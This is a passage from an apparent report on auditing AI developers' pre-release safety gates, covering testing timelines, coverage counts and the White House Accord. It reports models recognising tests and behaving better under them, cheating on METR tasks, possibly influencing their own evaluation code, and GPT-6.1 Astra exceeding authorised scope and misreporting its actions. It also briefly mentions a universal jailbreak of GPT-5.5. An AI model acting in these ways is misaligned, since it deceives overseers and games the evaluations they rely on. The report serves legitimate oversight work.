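The new policy affected how Anthropic discussed a pause that summer. In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two companies. Anthropic's conclusion may be correct, but like OpenAI's decision to release Astra, it depends on the company's own argument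 about its safeguards. An auditor would also have to check that Anthropic follows the safeguards it describes.

### When a rival goes first

The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in response to a rival without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI does so, it must share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival.

The reasoning behind the clause is partly sound, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected one. But the condition that OpenAI keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weak. If the least careful developer of a comparable model has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with only slightly more. The main protection is then the separate condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI makes that judgement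 itself.

The clause doesn't require OpenAI to prove that the rival caused harm, and it covers systems the rival has developed but not released. The facts about an unreleased model would be very hard to confirm, since its safeguards may exist only in the rival's internal documents. An auditor should not accept a news report or a rumour from a former employee as confirmation.

Rivals can also affect an ordinary launch decision without anyone invoking the clause. OpenAI instructs its Safety Advisory Group to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, including models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. Unlike the clause, this instruction doesn't require OpenAI to announce an adjustment or stay ahead of the rival. The group could accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and the published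 decision might contain only the word "sufficient".

OpenAI publicly justified releasing Astra by the strength of its safeguards, not by a rival's conduct. To check whether competitors also influenced the decision, an auditor should read the advisory group's full reasoning and look for any comparison with another company's model. If the group would have rejected the same safeguards without that comparison, OpenAI has lowered its standard because of a rival, and the clause requires it to say so publicly.

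## Checking the timetable: reviews squeezed by a fixed launch date

Even a clear, honestly interpreted threshold is useful only if the test results arrive before the launch. When a company has fixed the launch date, any delay in building the product shortens the review.

Suppose the invented bank-software company plans to finish version 5 on 20 April and launch it on 1 June. That leaves four weeks for tests, then ten working days for the safety panel's review. But the engineers finish on 18 May. If the launch date doesn't move, the delay uses up all four weeks of testing.

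The product team can drop the slowest tests, such as a trial in which fraud investigators spend three weeks trying to trick the assistant. It can run tests in April on an unfinished build and assume the results hold for the final one. Or it can test during the panel's ten days. Testing might then reveal a serious problem on 28 May, after the banks have told their customers about the launch. A month's delay would now be much more disruptive than in March, and the head of safety faces the kind of schedule pressure that Boeing's staff felt over the 737 MAX.

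### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. That July, three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

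A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, defended the work. He knew time would be tight, and in April he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted it was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

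These accounts agree on most of the facts. The fallback is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour, because reviewers could have rejected the new version without cancelling the launch. It also makes the party invitations less damning, since OpenAI could have celebrated either version. But a fallback helps only if the tests find the problem before launch and someone has time to think about the results. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that its time for analysis would be limited. An auditor should ask what result would have counted as alarming, and whether the earlier version had passed the same tests.

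The rushed week was also only part of the testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled by the blogger miclchen, quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers, who attack a model to expose its faults, had used snapshots of GPT-4o since early March. They had about ten weeks before the launch, though not with the final model.

### The reports of April 2025

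*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 11 April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the new pace "reckless".

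The Financial Times' sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had promised to test how far a model could be misused, such as to develop biological weapons. This can involve fine-tuning (training the model further on specialised data), and it requires custom datasets and outside experts. The company had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions saved during development, instead of the model it released.

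OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning tests.

The six months of testing for GPT-4 are an imperfect benchmark, because testers probably spent part of that time devising methods they could reuse on later models. Some testers also had more than a few days with o3, the model OpenAI was about to launch when the article appeared. OpenAI said METR worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, while METR wrote of "only three weeks", according to miclchen. But testers took much longer than three weeks to find the worrying capabilities in GPT-4.

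### How long outside testers had in 2026

Few published figures suggest that outside testers have gained time since 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed how long some outside testers had with their models, Anthropic in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) described a case in which a regular tester had no time at all.

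| Model and 2026 release | Outside tester | Time before release | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | An early snapshot | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Apollo Research | 3 days | A near-final version | OpenAI |
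| Claude Mythos 5.1, by September | UK AI Security Institute | None | None | Ticong |

For comparison, METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Many companies don't publish testing times, so these cases may not be typical. miclchen used an AI model to compile the list and checked only some of the entries, so an auditor should check the original documents.

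A short testing window can weaken the evidence a review produces, as Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Apollo expected that designing better experiments would take a long time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published that decision and told readers not to count the testing as evidence either way.

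In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now had days to test a model, when they used to have weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Testers who need a company's invitation to examine its next model are poorly placed to demand more time with the current one.

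More days don't guarantee a better answer, though. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of its figures robust.

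A delayed launch can also leave outside testers little time. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, but Apollo still had only three days with the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the testing time was so short.

### The chance of finding a fault in time

A simple model shows how much a shorter test can miss. Assume that a product contains one serious fault from the start, that testers do the same amount of work each day, and that they recognise the fault when they see it. Assume also that their chance of finding it is the same every day and that they need 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then:

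1 − exp(−t/60)

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 28 (about 20 business days) | 37% |
| 60 | 63% |
| 180 | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance in seven days, the testers would have to be about 26 times as productive. That multiple, *k*, solves 1 − exp(−7*k*/60) = 0.95, which gives *k* = 60 × ln(20) ÷ 7.

OpenAI's argument about automation could therefore be right, but only if its tools increased productivity by about that much for the fault in question. A company can check this by planting known faults in a test build and measuring how long its old and new methods take to find them.

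The model also shows that reviewers learn little from a week without findings. If they initially put the chance of such a fault at 50 per cent, they should still put it at about 47 per cent after seven days without a finding. After 180 days without one, they could lower it to about 5 per cent.

The 60-day average is an assumption. It is close to the two months in the GPT-4 story, but one discovery can't establish an average, and many faults are much easier to find. If the average were five days, a week of testing would find the fault about 75 per cent of the time. The constant rate is also a simplification. Testers who have seen a fault in an earlier model may find it again within an hour, but they may not find a new kind of fault until they have learned how the model behaves. In that case, they would be even less likely to find it in the first week than the table shows.

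### Which tests automation speeds up

Automation works best for tests that a computer can both run and mark, such as question sets, coding tasks and known tricks for getting past safeguards. A company with enough processors can run thousands of these at once. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.6 on about 2,400 investigations in which another AI model played the auditor. In a separate exercise, it launched 20 auditing agents at a time, had a model propose new lines of inquiry from their findings, and repeated this about 50 times, which human testers could not have done in a few days.

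OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on such tests to keep up with frequent model updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The in-depth reviews that supplement the tests are harder to speed up.

Trials with people are the clearest example of tests that are hard to shorten. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had reported a controlled trial of whether its model helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte then graded the plans. A company can save time by recruiting participants in advance, as OpenAI did with its evaluators for GPT-4o, and by running several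 groups at once. But cutting a two-day task to two hours wouldn't produce the same information.

Expert criticism of the tests is also slow. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review lasting several weeks, in which outsiders examined how the company had estimated the worst uses of its gpt-oss models. Their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final procedure. New tests can be both slow and expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

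Suppose a product has two independent faults, each of which takes 60 days to find on average. Automated tests can find one of them, and only human experts can find the other. If automation makes the first search 26 times as fast, the testers have a 95 per cent chance of finding that fault in a week. Their chance of finding the fault that needs experts is still 11 per cent, so their chance of finding both is only about 10 per cent. A company that reports the average speed of its tests would hide this difference.

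Running an automated test more often doesn't correct a bias in it either. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. If the model behaves better because it recognises a test, more runs will repeat the misleading result and make reviewers more confident in it.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested the model, and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, and that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic thought the risk was low for this model because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. But that finding relied partly on the same evaluation process, so the argument is partly circular. An auditor should check whether a person, or at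 least a different model, reviewed each change to the test software.

### Testing a version that nobody will use

Testing early versions of a model is sensible, since it can do harm before its release and early tests leave time to fix problems. But early tests shouldn't replace the final ones unless the company checks what changed in between.

Sometimes a model changes little between early testing and release. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. For many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is a cautious way to use early versions, because a low final score doesn't offset a high earlier one.

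Safeguards are different, since companies often adjust them until just before launch. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that made GPT-5.5 answer every harmful hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and its own tests indicated that the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the institute could not verify this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributed the failure to a configuration problem in the version the institute received. The first test therefore led to a repair, but no independent tester confirmed that the repair worked before the public relied on it.

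A company may also save time by applying one product's test results to another. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but more computing power per answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra power could affect the risk. A company that does this hides nothing, as long as it records why it considered each skipped test unnecessary.

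### Meta's automated risk reviews

A company can also meet a launch date by shortening the review. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. Until then, staff had reviewed most new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launching.

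Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". This is reasonable, since exempting routine changes leaves reviewers more time for the dangerous ones. But NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The speed of the decision matters less here than who supplies the evidence. An experienced reviewer can ask about a risk that the product team has overlooked, whereas an automated system working from a questionnaire depends heavily on what the team already knows and chooses to write. The team then checks its own compliance at the end. To test Meta's defence, an auditor could give a random sample of the instant approvals to human reviewers without telling them the outcome. If the reviewers often find risks that the system missed, the company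 has classified too many decisions as low-risk.

### Signs of a squeezed review

The auditor should first establish whether the launch date was set before the test plan. The date may appear in a customer contract, an event booking or a party invitation long before it appears in a safety document. Many companies have good reasons to set a date early, so an early date alone proves little. A test plan that exactly fills the days available is more suspicious, because someone probably worked backwards from the launch. The auditor should then look for a fallback plan, and for any earlier launch that the company postponed because of a test result.

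Next, the auditor should compare the tests in the original plan with those the team completed. For each skipped test, the team should give a reason and name the person who agreed to drop it. "Not enough time" is an honest reason, but the people who approve the launch should see it. Skipped tests tend to be the slow ones, so the auditor should count human trials and expert reviews separately from automated tests.

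The build identifier on each test result shows how much of the testing covered the final version. Suppose the bank-software company planned 40 tests of version 5. It skipped 6, ran 22 on the April build and 12 on the build customers received. The product team could truthfully report that it had completed 85 per cent of the tests, although only 30 per cent covered the final product. For the 22 tests run on the April build, someone should have listed the changes made since then and explained why they didn't affect the results.

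Finally, the auditor should list the release date alongside every finding and the dates on which testers opened and closed it. Any serious finding still open at release needs a signed decision to accept the risk until the fault is fixed. The auditor should look just as closely at findings that staff closed or downgraded in the last few days before launch. If the file contains a new test result, the team may have fixed the fault quickly, but if only the severity rating changed, the auditor should ask who changed it and what they had learned since the first rating.

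## Auditing and repairing the gate as a whole

The checks on labels, rollouts, internal use, thresholds and timetables each cover one way around a safety gate. A company can do well on any one check because its launch teams have switched to a different way around the gate. To audit the whole gate, someone has to make a single list of everything the company exposed to people or systems outside the development team and find out what happened to each item.

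The invented bank-software company tells its board that the safety panel reviewed all 12 of its major releases in the past two years. That is true, but the company took its list of releases from the launch calendar, which includes only what the product teams chose to call a release.

### Listing every exposure

The auditor chooses the period before asking for any files, so that nobody can steer the choice towards a good year. The auditor then lists the deployments in that period, using records that staff keep for other reasons: access logs and experiment settings for outside users, and computing bills and agents' passwords for internal use. Each line is one build, used by one group, with one set of permissions. A preview that moves from fifty partners to the public gets a second line.

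No set of logs is complete, so a list of exposures drawn from them will miss some. To estimate how many, the auditor can take 20 exposures from an unrelated source, such as error reports and support tickets, and check how many are on the list. If the list has 40 exposures and includes 16 of the 20, it is about 80 per cent complete and the true total is about 50. This total is probably too low, because a team that keeps a test out of one system tends to keep it out of others.

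### Matching exposures to reviews

For each line, the auditor looks for a review that covers the same build, users and permissions. A review counts only if its decision is dated before first use. At the bank-software company, the result looks like this.

| Kind of exposure | Number | Reviewed first | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Previews | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Limited tests | 8 | 2 | 25% |
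| Internal deployments | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| All exposures | 40 | 18 | 45% |

The board heard that all exposures had been reviewed, but fewer than half had been. The company had left 28 exposures out of the total, though nobody lied about any individual review.

The other 22 exposures need sorting. Suppose 5 have a dated exception from someone entitled to grant it, 7 were reviewed only after use began, and 10 have nothing. A fair report would tell the board that the company reviewed 18 exposures before use began, granted valid exceptions for 5, and let 17 go ahead without a prior review or an exception.

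A simple count treats a trial with five employees like a launch to a million account-holders. Weighting each exposure by its number of users would correct that, but it would give almost no weight to the overnight agent that had a password to the live payment system, because the agent had hardly any users. It is better to report the simple count and describe the most dangerous unreviewed exposures separately, with their permissions.

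A large developer may have thousands of exposures, too many to trace one by one, but a random sample can find a common fault. If one exposure in ten skipped its review, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those. The auditor should sample each kind of exposure separately, because a combined sample may contain mostly internal jobs and few previews.

### What a record without refusals proves

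Suppose the panel approved all 18 exposures that it reviewed in time. A sceptical director may conclude that it approves everything. If the panel's true chance of stopping a submission is *s*, the chance of 18 approvals in a row is (1 − *s*)^18. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest stop rate that the record cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15

A panel that stops about one submission in seven on average could therefore have produced this record. One that stops one in 20 would produce it about 40 per cent of the time. The company would need 59 approvals in a row to bring the upper limit on the panel's stop rate below 5 per cent.

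This calculation wrongly treats submissions as alike and independent. A strict panel may see few bad products because teams fix them first, so refusals can fall as a gate improves. Teams may also keep their riskiest products away from the panel, and the clean record does not cover the 22 exposures the panel did not review in time.

Changes required by the panel are better evidence that it works than refusals are. For each reviewed product, the auditor can compare what the team submitted with what users received, and see whether the panel lowered a limit, removed a permission or postponed the date. Eighteen approvals without changes would be much more worrying than 18 with conditions. The board could also test the panel by sending it an old submission with a serious fault added. This would take up to two weeks of the panel's time and probably use up some goodwill, but the board wouldn't have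 to wait years for a bad enough product to find out whether the panel can say no.

### Exemptions, reinterpretations and objections

The auditor next puts every exemption, reinterpretation and objection on one timeline with the test results and launches. This reveals patterns that no single file would show, such as one lawyer signing most of the exemptions, or exemptions clustering in the last week of each quarter.

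Suppose the company reinterpreted a rule five times after seeing test results, and each new reading made a launch easier. If readings were equally likely to help or hinder a launch, all five would help only about 3 per cent of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the company, because staff mostly ask for an interpretation when a rule is in their way. The number of requests the interpreter refused is a better guide.

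Objections may not be in the safety files. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. At Boeing, the reasoning about MCAS's repeated activation was in a meeting email, not in the certification records. The auditor therefore needs to search email and chat for each launch and note what the objector asked for, who answered and what changed.

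The auditor should start by interviewing the people who objected, including those who have since left. They should speak to the auditor alone, because a manager in the room would affect their answers. The auditor can ask what they expected to go wrong, what evidence would have satisfied them, and what happened to their jobs afterwards. The auditor should also interview the person who overruled them, since the objectors may have been wrong.

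The auditor can also ask a few engineers who never objected how they would get a feature to a client by Friday if the panel were busy. They usually know the quickest route, and the auditor can then check the logs to see whether anyone has used it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI provided a public example of a refusal in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). In internal tests, however, it did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

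Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Gangwar, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation. The difference matters to an auditor because a delayed model may still come out, perhaps under a new name.

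The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a launch. The company wanted to sell the model and had an expected launch month, but test results were enough to make it withhold the model from the public. Those results concerned how the model behaved, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework mostly concern what a model can do.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often the gate would block a release or how strict it is. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders need a way to determine how OpenAI made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and noted that the published information did not show how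 likely the model was to cause harm.

The refusal was also easier for OpenAI than it might have been. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so its customers had plenty of new models. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety, when looking careful was useful. The case is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a refusal left it without a competitive product, though the decision may have been sincere.

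An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could help settle this by checking whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it had the results. If the bar was "no worse than the previous model", OpenAI should also have compared the new model with earlier ones, because each small decline it accepted would lower the bar for the next model, as Vaughan found at NASA.

The auditor should also check what happened to the model inside the company. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, says that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. That research may be the best way to understand the fault, but the auditor should ask whether the model passed OpenAI's new evaluation before internal use.

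The last thing to check is how OpenAI judged the next model. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. The next model should have to meet the original standard and pass some tests that its developers have not seen.

### Repairs and their costs

Every repair to a gate costs time, money or flexibility, and a company that ignores the cost will probably abandon the repair under pressure.

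| Repair | Main cost | A way to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on capability and exposure | More steps need a review, and staff must test updates to know whether they count | Exempt classes of routine change in advance |
| Review as the default | Work waits whenever the reviewers are busy | Give small, reversible steps a short review |
| Interpretations fixed before results | The company may be stuck with a poor reading | Let someone outside the launch team correct it on the record |
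| Exceptions that expire | Staff must switch off working products or apply again | Build the end date into the access settings |
| A minimum testing period | Harmless products wait as long as dangerous ones | Set a shorter period for small groups and a separate route for urgent security repairs |
| A decider outside the launch team | Decisions take longer, and the decider knows the product less well | Give the decider technical staff and direct access to the build |

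A gate needs both capability and exposure triggers. Without an exposure trigger, it would miss an old model that gets a password to a payment system. It also needs a capability trigger to catch a model that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone outside the development team has used it.

Fixing a threshold in advance is now common advice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese technology companies and several European universities, recommends it for risks that may be widespread and hard to reverse. But a fixed threshold can still be open to interpretation. Before testing begins, reviewers could write down a few hypothetical results, including a borderline one, and decide what each would require. They would then have little left to interpret if the real result resembled one of them.

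Expiry dates are the easiest repair to enforce, because software can end access on the chosen date without anyone needing the courage to revoke it. Renewals also need a limit, and a second renewal should go to the board.

A minimum testing period should start when testers have working access to the final build, not on the start date in the project plan. The US government's voluntary testing scheme sets no minimum. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. They could submit one a day before, or not at all. Teams tend to plan for exactly the minimum, so the rule should extend the period if testers are still finding serious faults near the end.

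An outside decider gets no credit for a successful launch and much of the blame for a bad one, so they may refuse too often. Written reasons help because the product team can answer them and the board can see whether the refusals make sense.

The audit's findings should determine which repair comes first. At the bank-software company, 17 exposures went ahead with neither a timely review nor an exception. Ten of them never reached the head of safety, so making her more independent would not have affected those. The company should therefore first make review the default. A company that reviews every exposure but has ignored many objections should start with who makes the decision.

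### The objection that slow gates breed workarounds

Product teams often argue that strict gates make things worse, because people go around a review that takes too long. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the bank-software company reviewed all 40 exposures, the panel's work over two years would rise from 18 files to 40. Each file takes 10 working days, and two years contain about 500. If the panel handles one file at a time and files arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is:

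*W* = λ*E*[*S*²] ÷ 2(1 − ρ)

Here λ is the number of files arriving per working day, *E*[*S*²] is the average squared length of a review, and ρ is the share of time that the panel is busy.

| Panel's work over two years | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 18 full reviews | 36% | About 3 working days |
| 40 full reviews | 80% | 20 working days |
| 18 full reviews and 22 two-day reviews | 45% | About 3 working days |

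The work slightly more than doubles, but the wait becomes seven times as long. Few product managers would accept an extra month for a small test, and some would look for a way to avoid the wait. If the company gave the 22 smaller steps a two-day review, it could cover everything without a longer wait.

The objection is therefore a good argument for adding staff to the panel and reviewing some steps more lightly than others, but a poor argument for leaving any step unreviewed. Teams also have motives other than delay for avoiding review. Boeing's staff, for example, hoped to avoid pilot training over MCAS, and a faster FAA would not have removed that motive. An auditor can test the objection at a particular company by comparing the dates of skipped reviews with the length of the queue at the time. If teams skipped reviews even in months when the queue was empty, speeding up the panel will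 not help much.

### Displacement

A short review for small steps also gives companies a new incentive to describe a large step as small. Closing one route around a safety gate can move launches to a different route. Criminologists call a related effect displacement, where some of the crime moves to another street when police guard the first.

Suppose the bank-software company forbids unreviewed previews and changes nothing else. Two years later, the auditor repeats the count.

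| Kind of exposure | Before the ban: reviewed first | After the ban: reviewed first |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Previews | 3 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Limited tests | 2 of 8 | 2 of 14 |
| Internal deployments | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| All exposures | 18 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The company now labels as limited tests six launches that it would once have called previews. Total coverage is still 45 per cent, but the company can report that its coverage of previews rose from 33 to 100 per cent.

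A developer can also move a launch to another place or another company. Uber took its test cars to Arizona when California revoked their registrations. A partner can run a test that the developer's own rules would have delayed. A developer facing stricter release rules could also keep its best model for internal use.

The example assumes the worst case, in which every team with a blocked preview finds another route. In practice, some teams would give up or ask for a review. Even if coverage stays the same, the change may reduce harm, because a limited test usually reaches fewer people than a preview. The second count should therefore include the number of users and their permissions.

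The best protection is to apply a new rule to every kind of exposure on the same day, then repeat the whole count with the same definitions. But closing several routes at once, as the 2020 aviation reform did, makes it hard to tell which change was responsible for any improvement.

### What the White House Accord requires

Six American companies are now supposed to hire outside auditors by set dates. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (listed in some accounts as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described layers of oversight, starting with internal risk reviews, followed by outside auditors and then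 boards that independently review the auditors' reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

The accord gave no dates. The White House published them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
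| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance |

A company can meet all three December commitments by making appointments and an announcement, without reviewing any models. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. When a board committee meets in late January, its auditor could have started only a few weeks earlier and found nothing yet. Still, the accord gives each company's board a reason to ask for an audit, and the first contracts will probably influence later ones.

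Those contracts could differ greatly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter requirements might bring it business, but the coverage example confirms her point about scope. Using the same logs, an auditor hired to check "the review of major releases" would truthfully report 100 per cent coverage, while one hired to check every exposure would report 45 per cent.

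### Whether a published standard would catch these routes

No published standard appears to require an auditor to use access logs to list every exposure and match each one to an earlier review, though several documents cover part of the problem.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the international standards ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk, mainly address AI systems built for particular tasks. A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification also sets the scope of the management system that the certifier examines. If the company leaves out research tests or internal agents, it can pass while most of its exposures go unreviewed.

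Desai describes a newer American service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with certification of AI agents under the AIUC-1 scheme. The service includes quarterly technical tests, which might reveal that an agent has gained new powers since its last review. But a SOC 2 examination covers a system that the company's management describes, and the company could start and finish a limited test of its own between quarterly visits.

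Bank supervisors could detect one route around the gate by examining the software company's customers. The US regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in payments, with sections on documentation, internal audit and independent challenge. An examiner could ask the two banks that tried version 5 in April when they began using it, regardless of what the software company called the trial. Because the framework covers banks' use of AI, examiners applying it would not learn what the software company did with the model internally.

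A more specific standard may come from the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the government's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Its members would know where the workarounds are, but they would also be setting the standards that they have to meet.

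Public authorities may not learn of skipped reviews any other way. A launch that avoided review and happened to cause no harm is a near miss, and the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Until a standard exists, a board can write the missing requirement into the auditor's contract:

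"The auditor will choose which access and computing records to examine, and will use them to list every use of every model during the period by any person or system outside that model's development team. For each use, the auditor will report whether the reviewers had approved that build, for those users and with those permissions, before the use began. The auditor may interview any current or former employee alone, and will report directly to the independent board committee."

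The company would have to hand over sensitive logs and pay for several weeks of matching, and the first result would probably embarrass it. It can limit the security risk by having the auditor work on the company's premises. The board should agree on the scope before the auditor sees any records, and the company should publish that scope with the result so readers know which exposures the percentage covers.
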